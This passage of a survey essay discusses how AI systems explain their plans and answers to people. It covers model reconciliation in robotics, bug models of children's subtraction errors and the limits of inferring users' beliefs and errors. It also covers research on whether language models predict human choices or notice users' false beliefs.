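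A robot can also avoid explanations by doing what the human expects, but this led to worse routes in the examples Chakraborti and colleagues used. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

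Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map and, according to the theory, there was nothing to explain. The exact share is uncertain because the paper bases this comparison on 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced only 324. The threat of a 400-point penalty probably made people cautious. Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest that checking a route takes effort, because people aren't perfect planners.

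### When the human plans badly

Model reconciliation assumes that the human can find the best plan in her own model. Chakraborti and colleagues make this assumption explicitly in 2017, giving her the same planning ability as the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues call it the assumption of a "perfectly rational decision-maker" and concede that it isn't necessarily true.

If the assumption is false, the method can fail in at least three ways. The user may have an accurate map and still not see that the robot's route is the best one. Her model is then identical to the robot's, so the explanation is empty and she is still puzzled. She may also receive the right correction but not see what follows from it. For example, someone who learns that a corridor is blocked still has to work out that every other route is now longer. Finally, the method may answer the wrong question, because it compares the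 robot's plan with the best plan in her model when she had a worse one in mind.

The juror who knows about base rates but habitually overlooks them is a clear case of the first failure. She is missing no facts and has no false beliefs, so there is nothing to reconcile.

Sreedharan and colleagues offer several remedies. The human can name the plan she expected, so the robot only has to show that its own plan is at least as good. The robot can simplify the problem, for example by leaving out details or explaining one subgoal at a time. It can also give an example. If she asks why it didn't take a certain corridor, it can show her that one route through the corridor is longer. This doesn't prove that every such route is longer, but it may be enough for her to see the point.

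None of these remedies requires a theory of her irrationality. They give her some of the working, as the count of 100 cabs does for the juror, and would help almost anyone who found the problem hard. I think the best defence of the modest position is that an explainer can often make up for limited reasoning without diagnosing it. This defence is less convincing when a bias pushes people in a predictable direction, because a speaker who expects the bias can prepare for it. Sreedharan and colleagues themselves say that a systematic solution would need a model of what people can and can't infer, and that researchers are "still far from" having an accurate one.

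### When the robot doesn't know the human's model

The 2017 method also assumes that the robot has an exact copy of the human's model. That is convenient in a simulation, but few real robots will have such a copy. If the copy is wrong, the robot may explain what the human already knows and leave out what she doesn't.

One response is to plan for several possible models of the human at once. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot is unsure about four points in the commander's model, such as whether she thinks a certain path is blocked. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible models. The robot can look for one explanation that works for all of them, but it will probably include some things she already knows. It can shorten the explanation by asking questions first. In one case, the robot asks whether she knows that a particular path has collapsed. She says yes, and its plan then makes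 sense without explanation in every model she could still have.

*On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) goes further and has the robot begin with no knowledge of the human's model and learn about it from her objections. In the paper's example, block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot proposes to take A off B, put A on the table, pick up B, and place it on A. The human replies that it only needs to place B on A. The robot infers that her model is missing a precondition and tells her that it has to be holding B first. She then suggests picking up B and placing it on A. The robot explains that it can't pick up a block with another one on top, and she accepts the original plan.

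At the end, she still has a false belief about when the robot can lift one block off another. The belief didn't affect this problem, so the robot had no way to notice it. It would show up in a later problem where it led her to suggest an impossible plan. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know why the robot is doing this.

Ho and Tran assume that both sides are truthful, understand each other perfectly and use the same vocabulary. In place of a person, they used a program that always finds the best plan in its model. A real person might suggest placing B on A because she wasn't paying attention. The robot would mistake her lapse for a false belief and tell her something she already knew. To infer what someone believes from what she proposes, a system has to assume something about how well she reasons. Without a model of reasoning errors, it assumes she reasons well, and it may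 never get evidence against this, because it can attribute any mistake to a missing fact.

### Keeping several guesses open

A system can assign a probability to each candidate model of the human instead of settling on one. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, update these probabilities after every argument in a conversation. If the person gives an argument A probability p, the probabilities of the candidates that agree with A are scaled to add up to p, and those of the rest to 1 − p. Within each group, the probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another.

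In their example, four candidates each start with a probability of 25%. The system makes an argument that agrees only with the first candidate, and the person trusts it moderately, which the system converts to a probability of 62%. The first candidate rises to 62%, and the others fall to about 13% each. The person then replies with an argument that agrees with the third and fourth candidates, and says she is 90% sure of it. Those two rise to 45% each, while the first drops to about 8% and the second to about 2%.

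The conversion from trust to probability uses a curve from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. The curve reflects their finding that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. So the method includes a small model of human error, though it is otherwise about beliefs.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 143 people, after excluding 7 of the 150 they recruited. Participants discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each round, they rated their trust in the assistant's argument, chose one of five counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue from most to least likely. The researchers then compared each person's ranking with the one the method predicted.

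The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.75 in 55% of cases. With four items and no ties, that means the rankings were identical or differed by one swap of neighbours. Random guessing would produce such a match about 17% of the time, so the method tracks people's views to some extent. The same update rule without the bias curve reached that level in 50% of cases, so the benefit of the error model was about five percentage points. Tang and colleagues don't report a significance test for the difference.

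Participants' trust in the assistant's arguments also rose from round to round. Among those who did three rounds, it went from 0.51 to 0.55 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had prepared the arguments in advance, and there was no comparison group whose views the assistant didn't track, so trust may have risen because the later arguments were better. The study tests whether a system can follow what people think, but doesn't establish whether this improves its explanations.

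### Starting from the question

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses no formal model of the human. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When something doesn't work, the user asks about it in ordinary words, such as why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup. The question reveals some of her beliefs, namely that there is a cup, that the robot has detected it and that the robot can grasp it.

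A language model picks out the object and the action and compares them with the robot's records in four steps:

1. It looks for the object in the database of things the robot can recognise.
2. It checks whether the action is in fact possible right now, in which case there is no real disagreement.
3. It checks whether the robot has detected the object in the current scene.
4. It checks whether an unmet precondition is blocking the action. If not, it concludes that nobody has trained the robot to do this.

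The robot then tells the user about the first mismatch, and she can reply that the robot is wrong. If it says that a drawer is already open, she can say that it's closed, and the system changes the robot's record. The original 2017 method doesn't allow this. Its corrections only bring the human closer to the robot's model, which helps only if that model is accurate. A wheelchair user looking at a drawer can often tell whether it's open more reliably than the robot can from its camera.

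Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It always correctly explained whether an object was missing from the robot's view. It identified unmet preconditions 79% of the time and gave suitable advice on how to recover 78% of the time. Some errors came from the robot's labels. The database listed a kitchen cabinet under an IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook the cabinet for an IKEA bag. With a short glossary of such names, accuracy on preconditions rose to 92%.

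These figures average ratings from one of the researchers and from the language model that wrote the answers, although the two agreed closely. No user study has tested the system yet. Still, the system weakens the objection that a robot needs to know the human's whole model, because a specific question may reveal the only part that matters. The method will have more trouble with confused users who can't say what confuses them.

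### Faulty procedures in subtraction

Teaching has a version of this approach for people who do get the reasoning wrong, which John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978). They noticed that many of the mistakes children make in subtraction aren't careless. A child may be accurately following a procedure that has a fault in it, which they call a bug by analogy with computer programs.

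Suppose a pupil works out 304 − 158 and writes 246. The right answer is 146. In the units column, 4 is smaller than 8, so she has to borrow, but the tens column contains 0. The correct procedure is to borrow from the hundreds, which turns the 3 into 2 and the 0 into 10, and then to borrow from the tens, which turns the 10 into 9. This pupil changes the 0 to 9 but leaves the 3 alone. She then subtracts correctly in every column:

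- Units: 14 − 8 = 6
- Tens: 9 − 5 = 4
- Hundreds: 3 − 1 = 2

The pupil's answer is exactly 100 too high because she never took the borrowed hundred from anywhere. Brown and Burton represent subtraction as a network of small steps, such as borrowing or finding the difference within a column. To represent this pupil, they replace only the step for borrowing from a zero with a faulty version.

The resulting model predicts both her right and wrong answers. She will get 534 − 168 right, because it involves no borrowing from zero, but on 503 − 167 she will write 436 instead of 336. Her answers also help to distinguish her mistake from those of other pupils. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger would have answered 254 to the first sum. One who misread 304 as 404 would also have written 246, but would probably get 503 − 167 right. A second sum can therefore distinguish between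 explanations that fit the first answer, but a similar test is harder to arrange for jurors who all answer 80%.

Brown and Burton built a game called BUGGY around these models. The computer acts as a pupil with a hidden bug, and trainee teachers give it sums until they can predict its mistakes. Brown and Burton also used the models to diagnose real pupils, by looking for the bug or combination of bugs that best reproduced a child's answers. They tried this on about 20,000 answers from 1,300 schoolchildren. A diagnosis that reproduces a child's answers may still not help anyone to learn.

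The modest position covers more errors than one might expect, because it can also explain bugs. The pupil's arithmetic is wrong, but she reasons competently from a mistaken rule, much as Fetch's operator plans competently from a faulty picture of the robot. A teacher can correct the rule without a theory of how children's thinking goes wrong. The approach does require someone to list the possible bugs first. This is feasible for subtraction, which has few steps, but much harder for a subject like politics or medicine.

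The case also depends on the mistake being stable. The juror who reads "80% reliable" backwards may well have something like a bug, and she should make the same mistake whenever she sees such a figure. But many people in Bordalo and colleagues' study switched answers when the wording changed from cabs to urns. A pupil with a faulty borrowing rule would still borrow incorrectly if the sum were about apples. A model of the people who switched would need to include what each wording led them to notice, as well as their false beliefs and faulty rules.

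## The case for giving the reasons and letting people ask

People who answer the cab problem differently when it is about urns instead are hard to model, but a system could try to explain the problem to them without modelling them. It would state its true and relevant reasons clearly and then answer whatever they asked. To explain the problem to a juror, it would need to know about cabs and witnesses but almost nothing about that juror.

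Three arguments support giving the reasons and letting people ask. The practical argument is that detailed user models are hard to build, unreliable and often unnecessary. The epistemic argument is that people who look irrational often have sensible reasons that the system has no information about. The moral argument is that managing someone's beliefs is different from reasoning with her. Better technology might weaken the practical argument, but it wouldn't affect the moral one.

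### What a conversation reveals about someone

Many researchers in the 1980s assumed that a helpful system has to know its user. *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* (1989), for example, treats such knowledge as a requirement for communicating cooperatively. In *Realism about user modelling*, Sparck Jones (1989) objected that systems would soon reach the limit of what they could find out about their users. She argued that even a system with full command of ordinary language, which no computer had at the time, would get too little evidence from most conversations.

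In her main example, a clerk at a benefits office enters the answers of a disabled 89-year-old widow. The widow reports a pension of £17.03 and occasional gifts of £2 from a priest's poor box, and says that her daughter sometimes visits. Each of these details suggests that she is honest. But the three pence might only show that she likes to be exact. She also hasn't mentioned her housing, either because she doesn't know it matters or because she is hiding something.

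Several weak clues may still be weak evidence when combined. Sparck Jones gives no figures, but suppose each of the three clues is 1.5 times as likely to come from an honest claimant as from a dishonest one. If the system starts with a 50% probability that she is honest and the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, which raises that probability to about 77%. If the system then assumed she was honest, it would still have nearly a one in four chance of being wrong. The clues probably aren't independent, though, because the same clerk passed them all on.

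Sparck Jones separates the facts a system needs for its decision from everything else about the user. The widow's age and disability determine her benefit, so the system has to get them right. Her religion and her suspicion of officials don't affect the amount, but they might help the system explain it in a way she finds acceptable. People have countless properties like these and usually reveal them only indirectly, so the system tends to have the worst evidence about the properties that are useful mainly for tailoring its explanations.

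Sparck Jones advises that systems should model users cautiously. Suppose a man asks a travel system whether he can get to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy trains or dislike flying. If the system guesses that he wants fun and suggests the Orient Express, but he is short of money, the reply will seem odd to him. The system could ask about his reasons, but he may not have any and may find the question annoying. She suggests that the system should list the trains with their times, types and costs, which gives him "sufficient information for him to apply his own model of himself".

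This works because the traveller knows what he wants. The juror who reads "80% reliable" backwards doesn't realise it, so the argument is stronger for goals and tastes than for misconceptions. Sparck Jones treats teaching programs as a partial exception, because they cover narrow, well-structured subjects and have to make decisions about what the pupil knows. She also considers only a single session. A chatbot with months of someone's messages has more evidence than the benefits office did, though much of it may be just as ambiguous.

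John Self made a similar case about tutoring in "Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling" (1990). *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* (Thomson and Mitrovic, 2010) summarises his view that a complete and correct student model is out of reach but a partial one can still be useful. His advice was to avoid guessing, to diagnose only what the system can treat, and to empathise with the student.

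Under Self's rule, a system that would show every juror the count of 100 cabs doesn't need to diagnose why any of them said 80%. But if it would show the court's test sample to the juror who misread the figure, it needs to identify her. The rule therefore removes only the parts of a user model that wouldn't change the explanation.

### Repairing an explanation after "huh?"

Stating the reasons plainly doesn't help someone who can't follow them, so a system also needs a way to recover when an explanation fails. Most expert systems of the 1980s, programs that gave specialist advice, could present each explanation in only one way. Moore and Swartout proposed in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (1989) that a system record what it was trying to convey, how it did so and what it assumed. The system could then use the person's reaction to decide what to say next.

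In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris gives the example of a program that suggests improvements to code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp has two commands for storing a value, setq and setf. Setq works only with simple named variables, while setf also works with other storage places. The user says she wants her code to be easier to maintain, and the program tells her to replace a setq with a setf.

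She asks why. The program has a record of how it derived this advice, with six goals that range from swapping the two commands to improving the code in general. It looks for the most specific goal that she is known to share, and selects making the code easier to maintain because she chose that goal herself. It replies that this is one of the changes it is applying to make the code easier to maintain.

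She asks why again, which is ambiguous. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, would have interpreted this as asking why the program was trying to make the code easier to maintain. Most people would be asking about the last thing the program said. The program uses its record to choose that reading, and explains that setf can assign a value to any "generalized variable", while setq can assign one only to simple variables.

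A user asks what a generalized variable is, and the program gives her an abstract definition. She answers "Huh?" The program's record shows that it has just tried a definition, so it gives examples instead, including the two parts of a Lisp pair.

When a definition fails, the program only has to try a kind of explanation it hasn't used yet, such as examples. The user may have lacked a concept or misread a word, but the program never determines the cause. If the examples fail too, she can say "huh?" again.

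The same records also help the program report its real reasons, because it builds its explanations from the knowledge that produced the advice. Paris acknowledges that some programmers will doubt that setf makes code easier to maintain, and thinks this makes it especially important for them to see the reasoning. A chatbot that recalls 41% from memory has no record like this to check when someone asks a follow-up question.

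The Lisp program does have a model of the user's goals and the concepts she knows, but its designers expected the model to be incomplete and partly wrong. The program records when an explanation depends on an assumption about her, and can favor explanations that need none.

Paris lists several prototypes, including one for diagnosing network faults and one for intensive care, but no test of whether people understood these explanations better. Zukerman and colleagues let people question NAG's argument about a murder, but measured their beliefs rather than their understanding. The practical argument has some indirect support. Plain facts have changed people's minds without tailoring, and some classroom trials have found little benefit from diagnosing each pupil's error.

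### Sensible reasons for a wrong answer

A system with plenty of evidence about someone could still misinterpret it. The philosopher Kevin Dorst discusses a human version of this problem on his blog, *Stranger Apologies*. He defines epistemic empathy as the ability to recognise that someone reached her opinion for sensible reasons, even when you are convinced she is wrong. He thinks people are losing this ability mainly because of cultural and political trends, but he also partly blames the research programme that Kahneman and Tversky began, which has produced a list of more than 200 biases.

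Such a list gives a system a ready diagnosis for anyone who disagrees with it. It would diagnose base-rate neglect in the juror who sees as many blue cabs as green ones on her corner, and belief bias in Professor H, though both may have had evidence that the normative model left out. A system confident in its diagnosis is also less likely to ask the question that would reveal this evidence.

Dorst argues more broadly that mistakes on puzzles don't show that people generally reason badly. In one well-known puzzle, people read a description of Linda, a bright and socially active woman. Many then rate it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Dorst points out that a trivial program could avoid this error, while human brains constantly solve much harder problems. He favours resource-rational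 analysis, which treats human thinking as close to the best that a mind with limited resources can do.

Dorst also mentions that GPT-4, then new, made the Linda mistake and neglected base rates, yet scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. He argues that if it had simply learned human flaws along with human strengths, its exam results would have been about average. This is weak evidence, because a language model could pick up a famous mistake from its training text and still do very well on exams. Its exam results also don't make its answer about Linda correct.

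A bigger problem for the epistemic argument is that sensible shortcuts can produce predictable mistakes. To save effort, the juror might attend only to what seems most relevant. That may be a good policy overall, but a system can still predict that she will overlook the 15%, and an error model needs only that prediction. Resource-rational analysis might improve on NAG's curves, because it would describe what causes the mistake. Dorst's view is therefore a good reason not to call people irrational, but it counts against error models only where people have evidence that the system lacks.

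Some of Dorst's readers also objected. One cited work by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which women who drank a lot of coffee were especially critical of a fake study linking coffee to breast cancer. They presumably knew no more about the science than other women, so it's hard to attribute the difference to better evidence, though it may still be reasonable to look harder for flaws in a study that would make you give something up. Attributing a mistake to someone is also sometimes the kinder interpretation. Another reader asked whether it wasn't more charitable to think that a politician's supporters had been duped than that they knowingly supported his behaviour.

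An explainer should probably ask for a person's reasons before diagnosing an error. Asking the juror why she says 80% helps the system tell whether she overlooked the 15% or knows something from watching the corner that gives it reason to change its own answer. This supports letting both sides ask questions, but not doing without a user model altogether.

### Managing people and reasoning with them

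Even an accurate model of a user's errors might lead a system to treat people badly. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), an essay on free will and blame, the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguishes two attitudes we can take to other people. We normally treat them as participants in a relationship, so we argue with them, resent them and feel grateful to them. We can also take what he calls the objective attitude, and see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. Strawson accepts that this is sometimes appropriate, for instance when someone is seriously disturbed, but he thinks that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can only pretend to reason with her.

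A program may not have attitudes, but it can handle a person's reply in either of these ways. Suppose the juror objects that the size of a company's fleet is no evidence about what one of its drivers did. The system could consider whether she is right, or it could treat her objection as a symptom of bias and look for another way to get her to accept 41%. If it does the second, nothing she says can change its answer, so she isn't taking part in an argument, even if it looks like one to her.

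The natural reply is that considerate teachers anticipate mistakes. If a teacher knows that pupils often forget to reduce the hundreds column when they borrow, he warns them, and nobody finds this disrespectful. Strawson allows for this when he points out that people who bring up young children can't take a purely objective or purely participant attitude toward them, because a child only gradually becomes able to take part in adult relationships. An adult juror hasn't agreed to be taught, but she may still welcome a warning.

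The moral argument therefore doesn't rule out error models, but it limits how a system should use them. NAG gave the overconfident Professor J two extra facts, which he could weigh for himself, but it could rely on Professor H's bias to give him a shorter argument. One rough test is whether the system could tell the person what it had predicted and then continue with its explanation. It could tell the juror that people often overlook the 15%, and she could answer that she hadn't. But it would be awkward to tell Professor H that he was getting a short argument because he was biased.

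Refusing to anticipate mistakes isn't always respectful either. A doctor who recites accurate reasons, knowing that most patients will misunderstand them, hasn't really reasoned with those patients.

### People who don't know what to ask

The most serious objection to this approach is that people who misunderstand something often don't know what to ask. The juror who reads "80% reliable" backwards thinks she has understood it. Another juror might accept 41% because she now believes that night-time witnesses are unreliable, and she has even less reason to ask for an explanation.

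Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, cite earlier research on face-to-face tutoring suggesting that lower achievers may be less aware that they need help or more reluctant to ask for it. They studied QUADRATIC, an algebra program that gives specific hints only on request. The 42 pupils, aged 14 and 15, each had two sessions of 30 to 50 minutes and took tests on expanding (x + n)².

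Pupils who started with less knowledge asked for help more often. Among the 20 who scored below the median on an initial algebra test, those who tended to ask for help instead of risking an error learned more. This fits the worry that a system that waits for questions will fail some of the people who need it most. But this is only a correlation in a small group, and all the pupils had to request their hints, so we can't tell from the study whether unrequested help would have worked better. Pupils who waited longer before asking also learned more, which suggests that a tutor shouldn't intervene too quickly.

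Defenders of the plain approach can reply that people don't need to put their questions into words. *Pointing* (Moore and Swartout, 1990) describes a system that lets users point at the part of an explanation that puzzles them. The system can identify what they are pointing at because it records how it built the explanation. A later system, described in *Generating Interactive Explanations*, lets people interrupt an explanation and then resumes it. Both methods help people who are confused, but not someone who wrongly thinks she has understood.

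A plain explanation can sometimes make the juror notice that its figure of 41% conflicts with her own 80%, which may prompt her to ask about it. The explanation can also warn everyone against reading the 80% backwards. Textbook authors deal with common misreadings in this way, using research into people's mistakes without needing a model of the particular reader. The drawback is length, because a subject with forty common mistakes would need forty warnings.

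The system can also ask questions to check why a user accepts its answer. It could ask the juror who distrusts night-time witnesses what she would conclude if this witness had said "green", and her reply would probably show that she had accepted 41% for the wrong reason. Thomson and Mitrovic use questions for a related purpose in a tutoring program for database design. The program shows students its estimate of what they know, and they can dispute it. But they have to answer a question before the program raises the estimate, because students often misjudge their own knowledge.

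There is some evidence that such discussions improve people's judgment of what they know. Thomson and Mitrovic describe an earlier experiment with CALMsystem, a science tutor, and 25 primary school children aged 10 and 11. Children who could discuss the tutor's estimates with it corrected their self-assessments significantly more than children who could only look at the estimates. Relying on people's questions is less risky if they can learn to notice what they don't know.

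Checking the juror's understanding is probably the defenders' best reply, but it brings them closer to the other positions. To choose a good question and interpret the answer, the system needs some idea of what the juror might have misunderstood.

### How much to infer and how long to keep it

Any system that reacts to a question already uses a small, temporary user model. When the Lisp program switched to examples, it had inferred that this user didn't understand this definition. QUADRATIC chooses hints using little more than a number from one to five. If a pupil succeeds after a level 3 hint, the next hint is at level 2. If she asks for more help, the next is at level 4. Sparck Jones accepts that even very limited modelling is "nevertheless still user modelling".

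The dispute is therefore partly about how much a system should infer beyond what someone has said, and how long it should store those inferences. Sparck Jones (1988) separates the model of the user from the model of the discourse in an earlier note, *User models, discourse models, and some others*. A system needs some record of the conversation to identify what "why?" refers to. That record might include the juror's failure to follow a definition. Concluding that she is bad at abstract thinking is a much larger claim about her, and it could affect every later conversation.

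If the system remembers nothing about a user, she may have to say "huh?" at the same point each time. But if it wrongly guesses that she won't understand something and keeps that guess for only one reply, she just has to read an unnecessary example. If it stores the guess, it may keep giving her simplified explanations, and she may never find out what it is leaving out.

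## Can AI systems tell what a user believes and where the user goes wrong?

An AI system has to infer a user's beliefs and mistakes from what she says and does. This is hard because the same behaviour can come from different mixtures of goals, beliefs and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even an observer who knew everything a person would ever do couldn't work out from her behaviour alone what she wants and how she errs.

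### One train ticket and three accounts of it

The proof splits a person into two parts. A reward function R records how much he values each action in each situation, and a planner p turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all his good sense, biases and blind spots. If π stands for what he would do in every situation, a pair of planner and reward function fits him whenever

p(R) = π

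Suppose a man takes the train to Istanbul when he could have flown. At least three pairs fit this choice:

- He wants to take the train, and he always does what he wants.
- He wants to avoid the train, and he always does the opposite of what he wants.
- He doesn't care how he travels, and he would take the train whatever he valued.

Watching him for longer doesn't rule any of these out. If he flies next time because the fare has dropped, we can say that he wants the train at one price and the plane at another. We can always define R so that whatever he does has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0, which makes him perfectly rational. If we then reverse both his values and his planning, we predict the same journeys.

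A friend might instead suspect that he wants the cheapest journey and wrongly thinks trains are cheaper. This also fits, and it's the only one of these explanations in which telling him the fares would help.

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, the absurd accounts are nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be. Every pair that fits contains enough information to work out π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. The three accounts in the list contain almost nothing except π and a short instruction, such as "give whatever he does a value of 1".

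The friend's account has to include much more, such as which false beliefs the man holds and how strong each of his biases is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need a huge number of such details.

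Realistic accounts are plausibly more complex, but this is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann do prove that every realistic pair has a counterpart with the opposite goals and about the same complexity, because turning p and R into −p and −R adds only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't settle even whether the traveller wants to save money or waste it.

The theorem is about goals, but an explainer faces a similar trade-off between beliefs and errors in reasoning. Ho and Tran's robot assumes that people reason well, so it can attribute any lapse to a false belief. A system that assumed people's beliefs were accurate would tend to find biases instead.

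### What conversation and shared assumptions add

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Most of us assume, for instance, that a traveller would rather pay less for the same journey.

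The system can ask the man why he took the train, but his answer helps only if the system assumes that people usually mean what they say. His answer is just more behaviour, and a man who always does the opposite of what he wants might also say the opposite of what he thinks. If the system makes that assumption, it can learn more from a remark like "I thought it would be cheaper" than from years of ticket purchases.

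This seems a reasonable assumption for most conversations about trains and cabs, so user modelling can still work despite the theorem. But the theorem shows that the quality of a system's inferences depends on its assumptions as well as its data. Honesty also isn't enough when people, like the juror who misreads the 80%, don't know where they went wrong.

The assumptions also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A system that learned one group's idea of sensible behaviour might treat another group's behaviour as mistaken when people in that group wouldn't.

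Another approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she'll probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign of a strong hand. Calling makes sense under either goal, even though the goals are opposites.

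If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The check would answer the question as long as the program's variables stood for what their names suggested. Nobody can inspect a human juror's reasoning this way, so an explainer has to rely on conversation and sensible assumptions.

Language models may have picked up many of these assumptions, since their training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models could uncover a user's unstated preferences through conversation. They generally could, but their success varied a lot with the task and the model. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge, so the results may not carry over to people, who are less consistent and sometimes don't know their own preferences.

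### Predicting people as more rational than they are

Researchers can test a model's assumptions about people by asking it to predict real choices. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) used choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems in which people chose between gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem. The study used the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave people feedback.

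A typical problem might offer a choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the risky option has an expected value of $6. Someone who always maximises expected value would take it, but many people would prefer the certain $5.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value, while people's choices correlated at only 0.48. The predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's choices, so they were informative, but they greatly overstated how closely people follow expected value.

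The difference between 0.94 and 0.48 probably overstates the gap. A model reasoning step by step gave an either-or prediction for each problem, while the human data were the shares of people who chose each option. An either-or prediction can more easily match an either-or rule. But Liu and colleagues found similar results when they asked the models to predict the shares, so this mismatch can't explain most of the gap.

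When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions' correlation with those choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64, while their correlation with expected value rose from 0.41 to 0.93. Its answers without reasoning fit a pattern of sometimes ignoring the probabilities. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, and these predictions were less rational and closer to what people actually did.

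"Rational" here means only maximizing expected value. Someone who takes the certain $5 may have miscalculated or may dislike risk, and a system can't tell which from her choices alone. If it treated every departure from expected value as a mistake, it might try to talk people out of their preferences.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what she chooses. They reused an experiment in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, giving up two other sweets to get it is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and people's ranking was 0.97, or 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of sweets.

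People's inferences in that experiment almost exactly matched those of a rational model. So people seem to assume that others choose rationally, even though their own choices are often irrational, and the language models made the same assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had this kind of shared assumption in mind. It helps a system interpret people as other people would, but it's much less helpful for predicting mistakes. Someone who hears the juror answer 80% may assume that she had a good reason, and a language model might well do the same.

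These were all 2024 models, and newer ones may predict people better. More recent studies have looked mainly at models' own choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, newer models were more neutral towards risk in realistic scenarios, and the paper suggests that they may simply have become better at applying the rule of maximising expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models answering without a reasoning step often barely responded to differences in expected value, much like GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers. A model could maximise expected value in its own choices and still predict correctly that people won't, so neither paper shows whether newer models predict people better.

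Even perfect predictions on choices13k would describe groups, and wouldn't tell a system what a particular juror will answer or why.

### Inferring a false belief and acting on it

People often reveal false beliefs when they ask for help. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice these beliefs. In one example, a programmer gets an error because Python can't find a package, so he asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but for a different copy of Python from the one he is running. If the assistant just does what he asks, the error will remain.

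Ruan and colleagues built 390 such cases from existing material on software, teaching, personal preferences and culture. This material supplied the true situation and the user's background. A language model wrote a description of what the user could see, a false belief that would make sense to someone who saw only that, and a request based on the belief. It also wrote a ten-turn conversation with more clues. An automated check filtered out implausible cases, and human raters gave the rest an average score above 4 out of 5.

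The researchers asked for solutions in two ways. They either asked the model to help, or told it to work out the user's belief and background first and then use them in its solution. The table shows the average solution scores, out of 100, for four of the six models.

| Model | Asked only to help | Asked to infer the user's belief and background first | The same, with ten turns of conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
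| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same information in the first two columns, but its solutions improved by 13 points when the researchers told it to consider the user's belief. It could evidently use this information but often didn't unless prompted. Telling it to think step by step, without mentioning the user, raised its score by less than two points, so the improvement didn't come just from thinking for longer. The instruction to consider the user's belief made Claude Sonnet 5's solutions slightly worse on personal preferences.

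The scores in the last column are much higher, but part of the increase may come from the additional facts about the problem in a longer conversation rather than from a better understanding of the user.

AI systems look better on other tests of theory of mind because those tests ask about mental states directly. Wang and Tong (2026) report in *Beyond Large Language Models* that Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 84% of 1,420 questions correctly on DynToM, a test about how people's beliefs, feelings and intentions change over a series of events. On BASIS, its solutions scored 42 when the researchers only asked for help. The two scores aren't on the same scale, but a system can do well on questions about what people believe and still accept a user's false premise.

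The same problem seems to occur in real work. Ruan and colleagues examined conversations between programmers and coding agents, and judged that about 47% of the instructions were incomplete or wrong for what the programmer was trying to do. The agents noticed this and adapted in only 19.1% of these cases. The analysis was exploratory, and outsiders can't always tell what a programmer was trying to do, but unlike the main test, it involved real users.

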